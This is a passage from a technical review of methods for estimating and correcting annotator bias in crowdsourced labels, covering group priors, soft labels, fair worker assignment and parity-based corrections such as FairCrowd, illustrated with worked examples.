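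GroupAnno, the model introduced in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021), pools information across annotators in the same demographic group. The paper found that native English speakers labelled 16.9% of a set of Wikipedia comments as toxic, while non-native speakers labelled 11.8% of the same comments that way. GroupAnno therefore builds each annotator's expected true positive rate from an overall average, an effect for each demographic group the annotator belongs to, and a personal effect. It builds the true negative rate in the same way, and a version of EM estimates all of these together with the true labels.

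Such a prior works like extra labels. Suppose that annotators in one group are right 80% of the time on average, and that the prior counts as much as 20 labels. Someone who gets three of five items right has a raw accuracy of 60% but an estimate of 76%, because five labels are little evidence. Someone who gets 60 of 100 right has an estimate of 63%. The estimate for a person with few labels therefore depends mostly on the group's average, even if that person's accuracy is far from it.

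In simulations with 40 annotators and four labels per item, GroupAnno estimated every group's rates to within 0.06. On one of the two artificial data sets, it labelled 92.5% of items correctly, compared with 91.1% for the two-coin model, which ignores annotators' groups, and 71.6% for majority vote. On three sets of Wikipedia comments, GroupAnno's classifiers were 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points more accurate than the two-coin model's.

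In *Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation*, Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023) combined GroupAnno with their own model and found the estimates unstable. GroupAnno hardly changed the errors in the combined labels, even though the simulated labels followed its assumptions.

GroupAnno groups annotators, so it does not model accuracy that varies with the item. An adaptation could give all cameras of one type a common prior for accuracy in rain and another for dry weather. The estimate for a camera with five rainy recordings would then start from the usual accuracy of such cameras in rain. Liu and colleagues do not test this. Pooling would reduce only random error, because the prior comes from the same labels and would include any bias that all the cameras share.

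### When accuracy varies with every feature

Separate runs are impossible when accuracy depends on many features at once, because hardly any two items are alike. Researchers then train two functions together. One predicts the true label from an item's features x, and the other predicts each annotator's error rates from the same features. If f(x) is the probability that an item with features x is truly positive, an annotator labels it positive with probability

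f(x) × TPR(x) + (1 − f(x)) × FPR(x)

Both accounts of the toxic comments fit the same equation. A value of 0.65 can mean f = 0.65 with no errors, or f = 0.5 with a false positive rate of 0.3. Other items help to decide between the two if the error rates are the same for all items, but if the rates can change with x, each item can have its own explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues call separating f from the error rates fundamentally challenging.

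For error rates that do not depend on x, Ibrahim and colleagues describe two conditions that together make the solution unique. Each category must have an annotator who recognises it almost perfectly, and some items whose features leave no doubt about the true label (anchor points). An extra term in the training objective can replace the first condition. The two conditions do not automatically guarantee a unique solution when error rates vary with the item.

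*Label Correction of Crowdsourced Noisy Annotations with an Instance-Dependent Noise Transition Model* (Guo, Wang and Yi, 2023) relies on anchor points, which are items whose true label is certain. The annotators' answers on these items show their error rates directly. A neural network learns from them how error rates depend on an item's features, then estimates the error rates on the other items. For each of those items, the method compares the possible true labels in pairs and keeps the one that makes the annotators' answers most likely. Guo and colleagues prove a bound on the method's error and test the method on benchmark and real data.

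The weak point is finding anchor points without the true labels. Choosing items that everybody agrees on would select all 15 of the harmless comments that the crowd in the table calls toxic. The network would then learn that annotators make no mistakes on comments of that kind. Anchor points protect against shared bias only if someone has independently confirmed their labels, which makes them gold tasks.

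Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu (2024), in *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers*, assume instead that each annotator has one confusion matrix that applies to nearly all items. The paper treats the few items whose features change that matrix as outliers. Labels from a single annotator are not enough to detect these outliers. Nguyen and colleagues prove that with labels from two or more annotators, and under certain conditions on the data, a suitable training objective can recover the classifier that error-free labels would have produced.

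Their method had the highest accuracy on all three human-labelled image sets in a comparison that Ibrahim and colleagues reproduce.

| Image set | Nguyen and colleagues | Best method with fixed error rates |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | 92.1% | 90.1% |
| LabelMe | 87.6% | 87.2% |
| ImageNet-15N | 93.7% | 81.1% |

The comparison comes from the paper that introduced the method, and Herde and colleagues list that paper among those that used default settings. In one of their tests, tuning every method moved one from ninth place to first and dropped the previous winner to fifth. The first two gains in the table are small enough that tuning might explain them, but the 12.6-point gain on ImageNet-15N is harder to explain that way.

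The result applies only to errors that happen "occasionally", which limits its use for item groups. If it rains in a third of the recordings, errors caused by rain are too common to be outliers. If only 3% of comments mention a minority, treating those comments as outliers may protect the classifier from the crowd's bias. But the classifier then learns mostly from other comments, and will classify comments that mention the minority well only if toxicity looks the same in both groups. None of the published accuracy figures is broken down by item group, so we can't tell from them whether modelling features narrows a gap between groups or only raises average accuracy.

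A more recent method, from Nakamura's (2025) *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, explicitly faces the same difficulty. It uses several imperfect human labels per text to estimate averages, such as the tone of speeches about immigrants by members of each US party. The estimates are valid if annotators' errors depend on neither the true label nor the content of the text, a condition that contextual bias violates. Nakamura provides a test for such violations, but researchers must label a small number of texts themselves to use it.

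### When annotators see the question differently

All of these methods treat departures from a single true label as errors, but on subjective tasks a departure may be an equally reasonable view. Suppose that outsiders call 40 of 100 tweets in a dialect offensive, and that speakers of the dialect call only 20 of those 40 offensive. Outsiders have a false positive rate of 25% if the speakers are right, and speakers miss half of the offensive tweets if the outsiders are right. The labels are the same in both cases, and the Dawid-Skene algorithm will tend to treat the view of whichever group supplied more annotators as the truth.

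*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured how well majority labels represent individual annotators. In one data set, 1,481 people judged whether texts were positive or negative. Average agreement with the majority label was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.27. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

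The lower figure does not show that Black annotators were less accurate. Each text had only about four labels, so the majority label depends mostly on who happened to judge that text, and it includes the annotator's own vote. But an algorithm that estimates accuracy from agreement would estimate lower accuracy for these annotators and give them less weight, moving the combined labels further from their view. The statistical tests by Liu and colleagues are circular in the same way, because they measured annotators' true positive and true negative rates against the majority vote.

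One alternative to a single answer is a *soft label*, which gives the share of people who would choose each label, such as 60% "offensive" and 40% "not offensive". Dawid-Skene also produces probabilities, but Ueda and colleagues show that these do not represent such shares. If ten annotators with an assumed accuracy of 90% split six to four, the algorithm gives the majority's answer a probability of 98.8%. That is sensible if there is one correct answer and the errors are independent, but it is badly wrong as a description of what people think.

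Ueda and colleagues therefore changed the model so that the soft label itself is the unknown quantity:

P(annotator r answers l) = sum over k of π_r(k, l) × Z_k

Here Z_k is the share of opinion for label k, and π_r is the annotator's confusion matrix. In a simulation with 1,000 annotators and 100 items, the average error in the soft labels was 0.016 for the new model, 0.021 for simple vote shares and 0.414 for Dawid-Skene. The simulated labels came from the new model, which gave it an advantage over vote shares, but that hardly explains the much larger error of Dawid-Skene.

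A soft label still depends on who voted. Ueda and colleagues want to estimate the opinion of a balanced panel, and the simplest way is to reweight the votes. Suppose that eight men and two women judge a comment, and that two of the men and both women call it offensive. The raw share is 40%. Giving each gender half of the total weight raises it to 62.5%, the average of 25% and 100%. Ueda and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average if the annotators from each group are typical of that group. But a single vote can change it a lot, because each of the two women now has a quarter of the total weight.

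Another option is to run the soft-label model separately on each annotator group's votes and average the results. In simulations with 200 annotators from one group and 400 from the other, this worked best with 150 or more items, while reweighted vote shares worked best with 100. Reweighting also came closest to a balanced panel on 18,528 answers from the Moral Machine website about whether a self-driving car should save male or female characters. Men's and women's answers differed too little to create a problem, so Ueda and colleagues changed some of them to add a bias. The methods have therefore been tested little on disagreements that arose naturally.

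Equal weight for men and women is only one possible choice. For tweets in a dialect, an organisation might give all the weight to annotators who speak that dialect. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that developers publish each annotator's labels, along with demographic information where they can do so responsibly. Other researchers can then recalculate the combined labels using a different group's view as the reference, which is impossible when a data set contains only the majority's answer.

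## Collecting labels differently where accuracy is low

Weights and statistical models are applied to labels an organisation has already bought. The organisation can also spend its labelling budget differently, on better views of the hard items or on annotators better suited to them.

### The price of repetition

In the example of dry weather and rain, it took about 60 annotators with 60% accuracy to match five with 80% accuracy, whose majority vote is right 94.2% of the time. For other accuracies, the number needed is roughly

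2.5 × p(1 − p) / (p − 1/2)²

where p is each annotator's accuracy, so halving the distance between p and one half roughly quadruples the cost.

| Accuracy of each annotator | Annotators needed to match 94.2% |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 250 |
| 60% | about 60 |
| 70% | 15 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 3 |

Raising accuracy in rain from 60% to 70%, perhaps by fitting a wiper to the camera, would save about 45 of the 60 labels needed for each recording. One label from an annotator with 95% accuracy would replace all 60.

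These numbers assume that annotators err independently. More votes cannot remove errors that all annotators share, so those errors limit how accurate the combined label can be. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which compares people and language models at predicting a group's views, therefore predicts that each extra label will help less as the budget grows.

### Mixing workers whose biases offset each other

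Goel and Faltings change who does the labelling. Their method has three steps.

1. Give every worker the same number of gold tasks of each of four types, one for each combination of item group and true label. The worker's answers give two confusion matrices, one per item group.
2. Calculate the share of tasks that each worker should receive.
3. Draw a worker at random for each new task, using those shares as probabilities.

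The second step is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. Write S_r for worker r's share and c_r for the worker's fee per label. The program maximises

Σ S_r × (expected accuracy of worker r)

under these limits:

- the shares add up to 1, and none exceeds β
- the false positive rates in the two item groups differ by at most α
- the average fee, Σ S_r c_r, is at most C

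The limit β stops a few workers from dominating the data. A similar limit can apply to false negative rates. Expected accuracy depends on how common each type of task is, so the organisation also needs to know the size of each item group and its base rate.

The third step ignores the item's group, which helps when privacy rules or the law prevent an organisation from using a person's race. The organisation needs to know the group only for the gold tasks. The same mixture of workers then labels both groups of items, so the false positive rate in each group is the average of the workers' rates for that group, weighted by their shares. Workers with opposite biases can offset each other, as in this invented example.

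| Who labels | False positives, comments mentioning a minority | False positives, other comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 30% | 10% | +20 points |
| B only | 15% | 25% | −10 points |
| Half A, half B | 22.5% | 17.5% | +5 points |
| One third A, two thirds B | 20% | 20% | 0 |

Suppose A is more accurate overall because A misses fewer toxic comments. The program gives A half of the tasks when α is 0.05 and one third when α is zero.

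The equality holds only on average. A harmless comment about the minority still has a 30% chance of a wrong label if it goes to A. More importantly, the method needs workers who lean in different directions, so it is least useful against a bias they all share. If every worker's false positive rate is at least 10 points higher on comments about the minority, so is the rate of every mixture of workers, and the program has no solution for a smaller α. Goel and Faltings say that the organisation must then relax its limits.

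The limits also apply to single labels. Goel and Faltings assume that when each task has several labels, making single labels more accurate also makes the combined labels more accurate. That is reasonable for accuracy, but voting can widen a small gap between two error rates when one is below one half and the other is above it.

### The test on predictions of reoffending

To test the method, Goel and Faltings needed answers from every worker on every defendant, but each of Dressel and Farid's 400 participants had judged only 50. They estimated each participant's error rates from those 50 answers and used those rates to simulate answers for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. They then compared their method with random assignment, which gave every worker an equal chance of being assigned a task, and greedy assignment, which gave as many tasks as β allowed to the workers with the most accuracy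 per dollar.

No worker could receive more than 1% of the tasks, and α was 0.01 for both kinds of error. As the number of gold tasks of each type rose from 5 to 55, the method's gaps in error rates moved closer to 0.01, and its lead over the other two methods grew. The method was about as accurate as greedy assignment when all workers charged $1, and beat it on both accuracy and fairness when more accurate workers were more likely to charge $3.

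The simulation probably overstates how well the method works. Each error rate is estimated from about 12 of a participant's 50 answers, so even if every participant had a true false positive rate of 40%, the estimates would typically be off by 14 points. The simulation treats these chance differences as real, so it contains more highly accurate workers, and more workers with opposite biases, than the real crowd did.

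### How many gold tasks are enough

Goel and Faltings also prove a guarantee. With probability at least γ, the true gap in false positive rates exceeds α by no more than

δ = 2 × √( [ln 2 − ln(1 − γ^(1/(2n)))] / (2N) )

where n is the number of workers and N the number of gold tasks of each type per worker. With 100 workers, 95% confidence and 50 gold tasks of each type, δ is about 0.6. An organisation that asked for a gap of at most 0.01 would be guaranteed only a gap of at most 0.61. Reducing δ to 0.1 takes about 1,800 gold tasks of each type, or 7,200 per worker.

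One setting in the experiment had 400 workers and 20 gold tasks of each type. In that setting δ is slightly above 1, so the guarantee rules out nothing. The measured gaps were far smaller, and the scale of the chart that shows them ends at 0.20.

The guarantee is so loose because it covers the worst case. With 100 workers there are 200 false positive rates to estimate, and the proof requires all 200 estimates to be close to the truth at once. With 50 gold tasks each, "close" means within about 0.3. The proof also allows for every estimate being wrong in the most harmful direction, which doubles the possible error in the gap. In practice, many of the errors cancel. If 100 workers had equal shares fixed in advance and false positive rates near 40%, the gap calculated from 50 gold tasks each would typically be off by only 0.01. The real error will be larger, because the program gives larger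 shares to workers whose estimates happen to look good. A second theorem limits the loss of accuracy in a similar way and is looser still.

Giving 400 workers even 20 gold tasks of each type requires 32,000 answers before anyone labels a new case. The same money could have bought about five labels for every defendant in the experiment. Measuring each annotator makes more sense when a few annotators each label many cases, as sensors do. With 12 camera systems, the formula requires about 1,400 recordings of each type per system for a δ of 0.1, which may be practical for equipment that will label millions of cases.

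Checking whether the crowd as a whole is biased takes far fewer gold tasks per worker than measuring each worker's bias. If 100 workers each answer five varied gold tasks of each type, the 500 answers per type are enough to estimate the average gap in false positive rates to within about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large bias across the crowd, but five answers per type from each worker are too few to choose between workers.

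### Matching each item to an annotator

If the organisation does know an item's context, it can use that knowledge in assigning the item. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, study annotators who can each take only a fixed share of the tasks. The best rule gives each task to the annotator with the highest value of

accuracy in this context − λ_r

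where λ_r acts as a price on annotator r's time, set so that the annotator receives exactly the planned share. With two annotators, the better one should get the tasks where the lead over the other is largest. These are not always the tasks with the lowest accuracy, as another invented example shows.

| | Dry | Rain | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary annotator | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| Expert | 95% | 85% | 60% |

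Suppose the three conditions are equally common and the expert can label one third of the recordings. Overall accuracy is 76.7% if the expert labels the rainy recordings, 72.2% if the expert labels a random third, and 70.0% if the expert labels the foggy ones. Fog is the hardest condition, but expertise hardly helps there because fog hides so much.

Wu and colleagues tested a version that learns each annotator's accuracy as it assigns cases. It made fewer errors than random assignment for every division of the workload they tried, with human annotators, language models and other classifiers. Choosing annotators by case can help because one that is less accurate overall may be more accurate on some cases. For example, of two older language models, LLaMa-13B answered 47% of a set of exam questions correctly and Cohere Small 32%, but Cohere Small did better on college chemistry.

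Having to learn the classifiers' accuracies adds errors. In one test, two classifiers labelled tissue images from a hospital that neither had seen in training. The error rate was about 23% when they shared the work equally, compared with 16% for a rule that had learned their accuracies from all the test data and had no workload limits. The method also needs the true label after every task. A labelling project has true labels only for its gold tasks, so the method would have to learn from those.

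Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, avoid this need by using a classifier's uncertainty to measure difficulty. Their method collects one label per item and minimises the highest expected error by sending the most uncertain items to the most accurate labellers who still have capacity. In tests on public data and on warranty claims at Ford, where technicians sort claims into categories, it had the highest or nearly the highest accuracy in most settings. But the method gives each labeller a single accuracy figure, so it cannot account for a technician who is good with some kinds of claim and poor with others. A classifier trained on biased labels may also assign high confidence to the items that annotators get wrong, so those items would not reach the best labellers.

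A third approach shifts the labelling budget between groups of annotators. Mehrotra and colleagues start with a random sample of human labels, use it to predict which groups a language model represents worst, and collect more human labels from those groups. In 20 trials with ratings of politeness, people aged 50 and over supplied an average of 12.2 labels instead of 9.2, and the error in the estimate of their average rating fell from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points. But the average error over all age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1 points, and from 3.9 to 6.0 in a similar test on offensiveness. With a fixed budget, extra labels from one group mean fewer from the others, and the same trade-off would apply to groups of items.

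Unlike the program by Goel and Faltings, none of these three methods limits the difference in error rates between item groups. A rule that maximises accuracy can even widen the difference. For example, Wu and colleagues' rule would assign the expert to dry-weather items if the expert's lead were largest on those items.

### Reviewers and relevant experience

Organisations can also focus review on conditions where accuracy is low, as Manzini and colleagues advise for coarse aerial images. They recommend committees over single reviewers, and separate labelling instructions for each type of image. But a reviewer who sees the same poor image as the annotator may add little, just as the expert adds little in fog. Where the image is the problem, a second view of the scene, such as the clear-weather photographs used for ACDC, is likely to help more.

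The choice of annotator matters more when accuracy is low because annotators are unfamiliar with the material. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation. They criticise the usual practice of selecting annotators by past accuracy, speed and agreement with others for ignoring the knowledge a particular task requires. In one study they describe, by Patton and colleagues, student annotators found less aggression in tweets from vulnerable communities in Chicago than community members did.

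Demographic questions are a crude way to find people with relevant knowledge. For *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) recruited 104 people to rate the harm in ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. They chose half for their direct experience of the topic, such as having migrated. These participants found the posts more relevant to their own lives, but the two groups' harm ratings did not differ significantly.

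A short conversation about the participants' own experience before labelling had a clearer effect, raising the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12 on a five-point scale. The increase was larger among people not recruited for their experience, and agreement between participants fell slightly. The conversation may have brought useful knowledge to mind, or simply suggested that the researchers expected to hear about harm. Because the posts have no agreed true labels, we don't know whether the ratings became more accurate. Telling annotators about a tweet's dialect, by contrast, led them to report less offence. For tasks with a true label, gold tasks from the relevant item group test suitability more directly than a demographic form.

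### An "unclear" option

Annotators who must choose between "vehicle" and "no vehicle" will guess when they cannot see. Suppose an annotator sees clearly in a quarter of rainy recordings and is right 90% of the time there, but guesses in the rest. Overall accuracy is then 60%. If the annotator can answer "unclear" instead of guessing, the definite answers are right 90% of the time, and a majority of three is right 97% of the time. Getting three definite answers takes 12 annotators on average, whereas a majority vote that includes guesses needs 60 annotators to reach 94%. This assumes that annotators have trouble with different recordings. If nobody can see the vehicle, they will all answer "unclear", and the organisation will know to look for another view.

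The saving depends on annotators knowing when they are guessing. If they answer "unclear" three quarters of the time but their definite answers are still only 60% accurate, the project needs about 240 answers per recording instead of 60. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) notes that the option can waste money, because workers should also be paid for honest "unsure" answers, so the same budget buys fewer labels.

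Evidence is mixed on whether annotators can judge their own uncertainty. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) cites several studies in which annotators' confidence was usually reliable, but also research showing that unskilled people overestimate their ability. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) gave 480 people an "unsure" option when they identified digits in images. Citing earlier work, it argues that the option does not encourage low effort and helps to identify ambiguous items. People can usually tell when a digit is hard to read, but someone who misunderstands a dialect may feel certain, so an "unclear" option is likely to help more with obvious difficulties such as rain than with unfamiliar language.

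If "unclear" answers are more common in one group of items and the organisation drops those items, that group will shrink in the training data. This may do less damage than keeping wrong labels. Ceccon and colleagues removed varying shares, up to 100%, of a disadvantaged group's items from the training data but kept the group in the test data. They concluded that missing items contributed less to unfairness in models than researchers usually assume, and that biased labels could be far more harmful.

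### When more labels make the model worse

Developers often save money through active learning, in which a model helps choose the items that people label next. Some versions collect more labels for whichever group the model performs worst on. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) tested what happens when the new labels are biased. The study compared five ways of choosing items, three of them designed to reduce unfairness.

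Li and colleagues' first experiment used US census records, in which about a third of men but a tenth of women earn more than $50,000 a year. They imagined a developer who uses high income as a stand-in for something else, such as whether someone's skills merit a high income. To create the "true" labels, they changed randomly chosen women's labels from negative to positive until the same share of women as men had positive labels. They trained the models on the original labels, starting with 10 people and adding one at a time up to 200.

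With one of the fairness methods, the model appeared more accurate for women than for men, and the gap narrowed as labels accumulated. Measured against the "true" labels, it was less accurate for women, and the gap grew. Women look easy to classify because answering "low income" for every woman matches the original records 90% of the time. But a model that reproduced those records perfectly would find only about 30% of the women who are positive under the "true" labels. More data brings the model closer to the records, and so further from the "true" labels for women.

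A method that targets the worse-served group will therefore request more labels for men. The bias also made comparisons between methods misleading, since the method that looked fairest by the original labels appeared least fair by the "true" ones.

The second experiment used 1,471 tweets, each labelled for offensive language by about ten crowd workers. For each tweet, Li and colleagues kept only the label from the worker whose accuracy differed most between African American English tweets and other tweets. As the model received more of these labels, the measured accuracy gap between the two kinds of tweet approached zero, while the actual gap widened but stayed within a few percentage points.

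Both experiments are deliberately severe. The first changes women's labels at random, and the second keeps only the most biased worker for each tweet. The second experiment's reference labels are also majority votes, which may contain some of the same bias. The results show that the damage can happen, but they don't measure how large it is in an ordinary project. Before buying more labels, a developer can check for this damage by testing the model on independently labelled gold tasks from both groups.

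## Correcting the combined labels

An organisation that cannot buy better labels can still adjust the ones it has. Most methods for doing this aim for demographic parity, which can be measured without true labels but doesn't distinguish annotators' errors from a real difference between the groups.

### Before, during or after the vote

*Towards Fair Truth Discovery from Biased Crowdsourced Answers* (Li, Sun and Wang, 2020) proposes three methods for correcting bias in aggregation, also called "truth discovery" (TD). Pre-TD removes bias from the annotators' answers before combining them, FairTD corrects for bias while combining them, and Post-TD changes the combined labels afterwards. All three keep the parity gap below a chosen limit. In the paper's tests, FairTD produced the most accurate labels of the three. In some settings it was more accurate than aggregation without a fairness limit,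 because it also removed some low-quality answers.

FairTD gives each annotator r a bias term b for each item group a. Singer and colleagues write the model for item i as

label_{r,i} = Y_i + b_{r,a} + noise

where the noise follows a normal distribution with variance σ_r². The method estimates these quantities repeatedly, corrects the bias of annotators whose labels violate parity, and weights the annotators by their estimated accuracy. It stops when the parity gap is within the limit and the estimates have settled, but there is no proof that this always happens.

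The equation suits measurements such as temperatures better than yes-or-no labels. An annotator's mistakes lower the average label on truly positive items and raise it on truly negative ones, but b moves both in the same direction. Suppose an annotator has a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.35 in a group where half the items are truly positive. The average label is 0.05 too low on positive items and 0.35 too high on negative ones, so the best single value for b is 0.15. This value captures the overall lean towards positive labels, but not how the error differs between positive and negative items.

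The term b does not capture differences in noise between item groups. If a sensor is right 80% of the time in dry weather and 60% in rain, whichever label is true, its two kinds of error cancel and b is zero in both conditions. The variance is also the same for every item group, so FairTD cannot give the sensor less weight in rain.

Post-TD flips labels according to the item's group until the gap is small enough. It adapts Kamiran and Calders's technique for cleaning training data. Because it uses only the combined labels, it treats a 3–2 vote the same as a unanimous one.

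### FairCrowd: a different cut-off for each group

Singer and colleagues designed FairCrowd to use the information that Post-TD ignores. It starts from the probability that each item is positive, which Bayesian aggregation and Dawid-Skene both supply. For majority vote, it uses the share of positive votes instead. Ordinary aggregation gives an item a positive label when this number is above one half. FairCrowd uses a separate cut-off for each group:

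cut-off = 1/2 + s_a β / (2π_a)

Here π_a is the group's share of all items, and s_a is +1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0. If the shares are 0.6 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 0, and β is 0.1, the cut-offs are 0.583 for group 1 and 0.375 for group 0. Group 1 then gets fewer positive labels and group 0 gets more.

β sets how many extra expected errors are accepted to narrow the parity gap. At β = 0.1, closing the gap by one more percentage point adds expected errors on 0.1% of all items, whichever group the changed labels come from. The cut-off moves further in the smaller group because changing 1% of its labels affects fewer items.

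FairCrowd corrects the labels only as much as needed to bring the parity gap within the tolerance ε. If the gap is already within ε, β is zero and no label changes. Otherwise, β moves away from zero until the gap equals ε. The program finds this β by minimising L(β) + ε|β|, where L is a convex function whose slope is minus the parity gap at β.

In an invented example, five inspection systems check recordings of a railway line, and each is right 80% of the time in any weather. It rains in 60% of the recordings. Faults are actually present in 30% of the rainy recordings and 10% of the dry ones. If the systems err independently, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities of a fault.

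| Votes for "fault" | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 99.8% | 96.5% | 63.2% | 9.7% |
| Dry | 99.1% | 87.7% | 30.8% | 2.7% |

Without correction, Bayesian aggregation labels 32% of rainy recordings and 8% of dry ones as faulty, a gap of 0.24. Suppose the organisation wants a gap of at most 0.10. Setting β to 0.1 changes no labels, because no probability in the table lies between one half and the new cut-offs. At β = 0.154, the dry cut-off falls to 30.8%, so all the dry recordings with three "fault" votes are labelled faulty and the gap drops to 0.18. At β = 0.158, the rainy cut-off reaches 63.2%. Labelling all the rainy recordings with three "fault" votes as not faulty would cut the gap to 0.08, which is more than necessary.

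FairCrowd therefore relabels each rainy recording with three "fault" votes as "no fault" with a probability of 79%, which brings the expected gap to exactly 0.10. In earlier theory, Denis and colleagues assumed that probabilities vary continuously, so that a cut-off could produce any gap. Only a few probabilities occur when each item has a handful of votes, and Singer and colleagues extended the theory to cover this case.

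Assigning labels at random has a drawback when the items are people: two defendants with the same votes and the same race can receive different labels, and running the program again can swap them. An organisation could instead collect another label for each borderline item, where the existing votes are least informative.

If the probabilities are correct, no other rule within the same parity limit makes fewer errors. If they are wrong, FairCrowd still meets the limit but may change the wrong labels. Dawid-Skene often puts probabilities very close to 0 or 1, and the search for β then fails. Singer and colleagues therefore spread out all the probabilities above 0.96 according to their rank. As printed, their formula spreads them from almost 0 up to 1, which would turn about half of the most certain positive labels negative. This is probably a misprint, because so many changed labels would be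 hard to reconcile with the high scores they report.

### The test results

Singer and colleagues compared FairCrowd with Post-TD and FairTD on four data sets. The synthetic one has 2,000 items, each labelled by five of 100 annotators. Crowd Judgment has the 1,000 defendants from Dressel and Farid's experiment, grouped by race. The third set has 5,000 Jigsaw comments, grouped by whether they mention a discriminated group. The fourth has the 50,000 social media comments of Measuring Hate Speech, grouped by whether they target a gender identity.

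They measured quality by the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

FairCrowd and Post-TD generally brought the parity gap to the requested level, although Post-TD may have missed it on Jigsaw at the strictest setting, 0.01. FairCrowd had higher F1 scores than Post-TD on the first three data sets, especially at strict settings. On Measuring Hate Speech, where positive labels are rare, the results varied more and FairCrowd was only competitive. Each result is an average over ten test sets, each a random 60% of the same data, so the sets overlap heavily and the variation between them understates the uncertainty.

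FairTD did not finish within 30 hours on Jigsaw or Measuring Hate Speech. FairCrowd and Post-TD took less than two seconds. On the two smaller data sets, where FairTD did finish, majority vote followed by FairCrowd did at least as well as FairTD's more elaborate way of combining labels.

Majority vote also beat Bayesian aggregation on Jigsaw, even though the Bayesian version used true labels to count each annotator's errors. Singer and colleagues explain that Jigsaw's annotators are highly reliable and that many of them labelled only a few comments. Estimated weights therefore add random error and have little to correct. Bayesian aggregation did best on the synthetic data and Crowd Judgment. This version is useful only as a benchmark, because an organisation that already had the true labels would not need a crowd.

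Stricter limits usually lowered the F1 score, but with majority vote on Crowd Judgment it stayed about the same at every setting. Accuracy may still have fallen, because an extra positive label raises F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A chart in Singer and colleagues' slides shows F1 scores between 0.60 and 0.72 for this data set, so predicting that someone will reoffend can raise F1 even if the chance is only about one in three. Lowering the cut-off for white defendants adds positive labels, which can keep F1 steady even if most of them are wrong.

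Those scores are also unimpressive in themselves. If 47% of the defendants reoffended (midway between the recorded rates for Black and white defendants), labelling everyone "will reoffend" would give an F1 score of 0.64 and a parity gap of zero.

The Jigsaw scores are much higher, between 0.92 and 0.99, but there was little to correct because the parity gaps on the chart reach only about 0.06. The two loosest limits tested, 0.07 and 0.08, probably changed no labels.

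On the synthetic data, the correction requires some labels to be wrong. The base rates there are 60% and 40%, so perfect labels have a parity gap of 0.20. Even someone who knew every true label would have to mislabel 7.6% of the items to reduce the gap to 0.01. In general, the smallest possible share of wrong labels is the smaller group's share of the items times the difference between the gap in the true labels and ε.

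### When parity is the wrong target

In the railway example, the inspection systems have no contextual bias because they are equally accurate in rain and dry weather. Enforcing parity would still remove the higher fault rate in rain from the labels. The table compares three ways of turning the same votes into labels. Majority vote represents equalised odds because it gives both conditions the same error rates in this example.

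| Aim | Faults missed, rain / dry | False alarms, rain / dry | Parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors (Bayesian aggregation) | 6% / 26% | 6% / 1% | 0.24 | 95.2% |
| Equalised odds (majority vote) | 6% / 6% | 6% / 6% | 0.18 | 94.2% |
| Parity gap of 0.01 (FairCrowd) | 26% / 4% | 1% / 13% | 0.01 | 90.0% |

FairCrowd misses more than four times as many faults in rain as the other two methods. In dry weather, it labels some good track as faulty, so engineers would inspect it needlessly. A railway using these labels to assign repair crews would conclude that rain has little effect on track faults.

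Bayesian aggregation isn't ideal here either, since it misses a quarter of the faults in dry weather, where they are rare. It treats a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad, which few railways would accept. If a missed fault is five times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off is a probability of one in six in both conditions, which gives the same labels as majority vote. It is better to protect rare labels by stating this ratio openly than by asking for parity. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues note in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* that the most important labels in inspection systems are also the rarest.

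The parity gap is almost meaningless when faults are rare. If 3% of rainy recordings and 1% of dry ones contain a fault, faults are three times as common in rain, but the gap is only 0.02. A system that never reported a fault would have a gap of zero and be right on at least 97% of the recordings in both groups.

The combined labels can also satisfy parity when they are much more accurate for one group than another. In the earlier example of five annotators whose accuracy falls in rain, the vote is right on 94% of dry recordings but only 68% of rainy ones. If the base rate is one half, FairCrowd would still change none of the labels.

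### When parity helps

Singer and colleagues choose parity mainly because it needs no true labels. It is also simple and widely used, and they cite research that found it relatively robust to contextual bias. They add that the true labels may themselves be unfair, in which case a large and accurate crowd would reproduce the unfairness.

The lack of true labels is a good reason when an organisation knows from another source that the base rates are equal. Suppose half of all comments mention a minority, and half of the comments in each group are toxic. Annotators have a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.35 on comments that mention the minority, and rates of 0.80 and 0.20 on the others. A majority vote of five then labels too many of the comments that mention the minority "toxic", and its accuracy on that group is 88%. With a tolerance of 0.02, FairCrowd changes the label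 to "harmless" for nearly all the comments in that group with three "toxic" votes. This raises accuracy there to 96%, almost exactly what Bayesian aggregation would achieve with known error rates.

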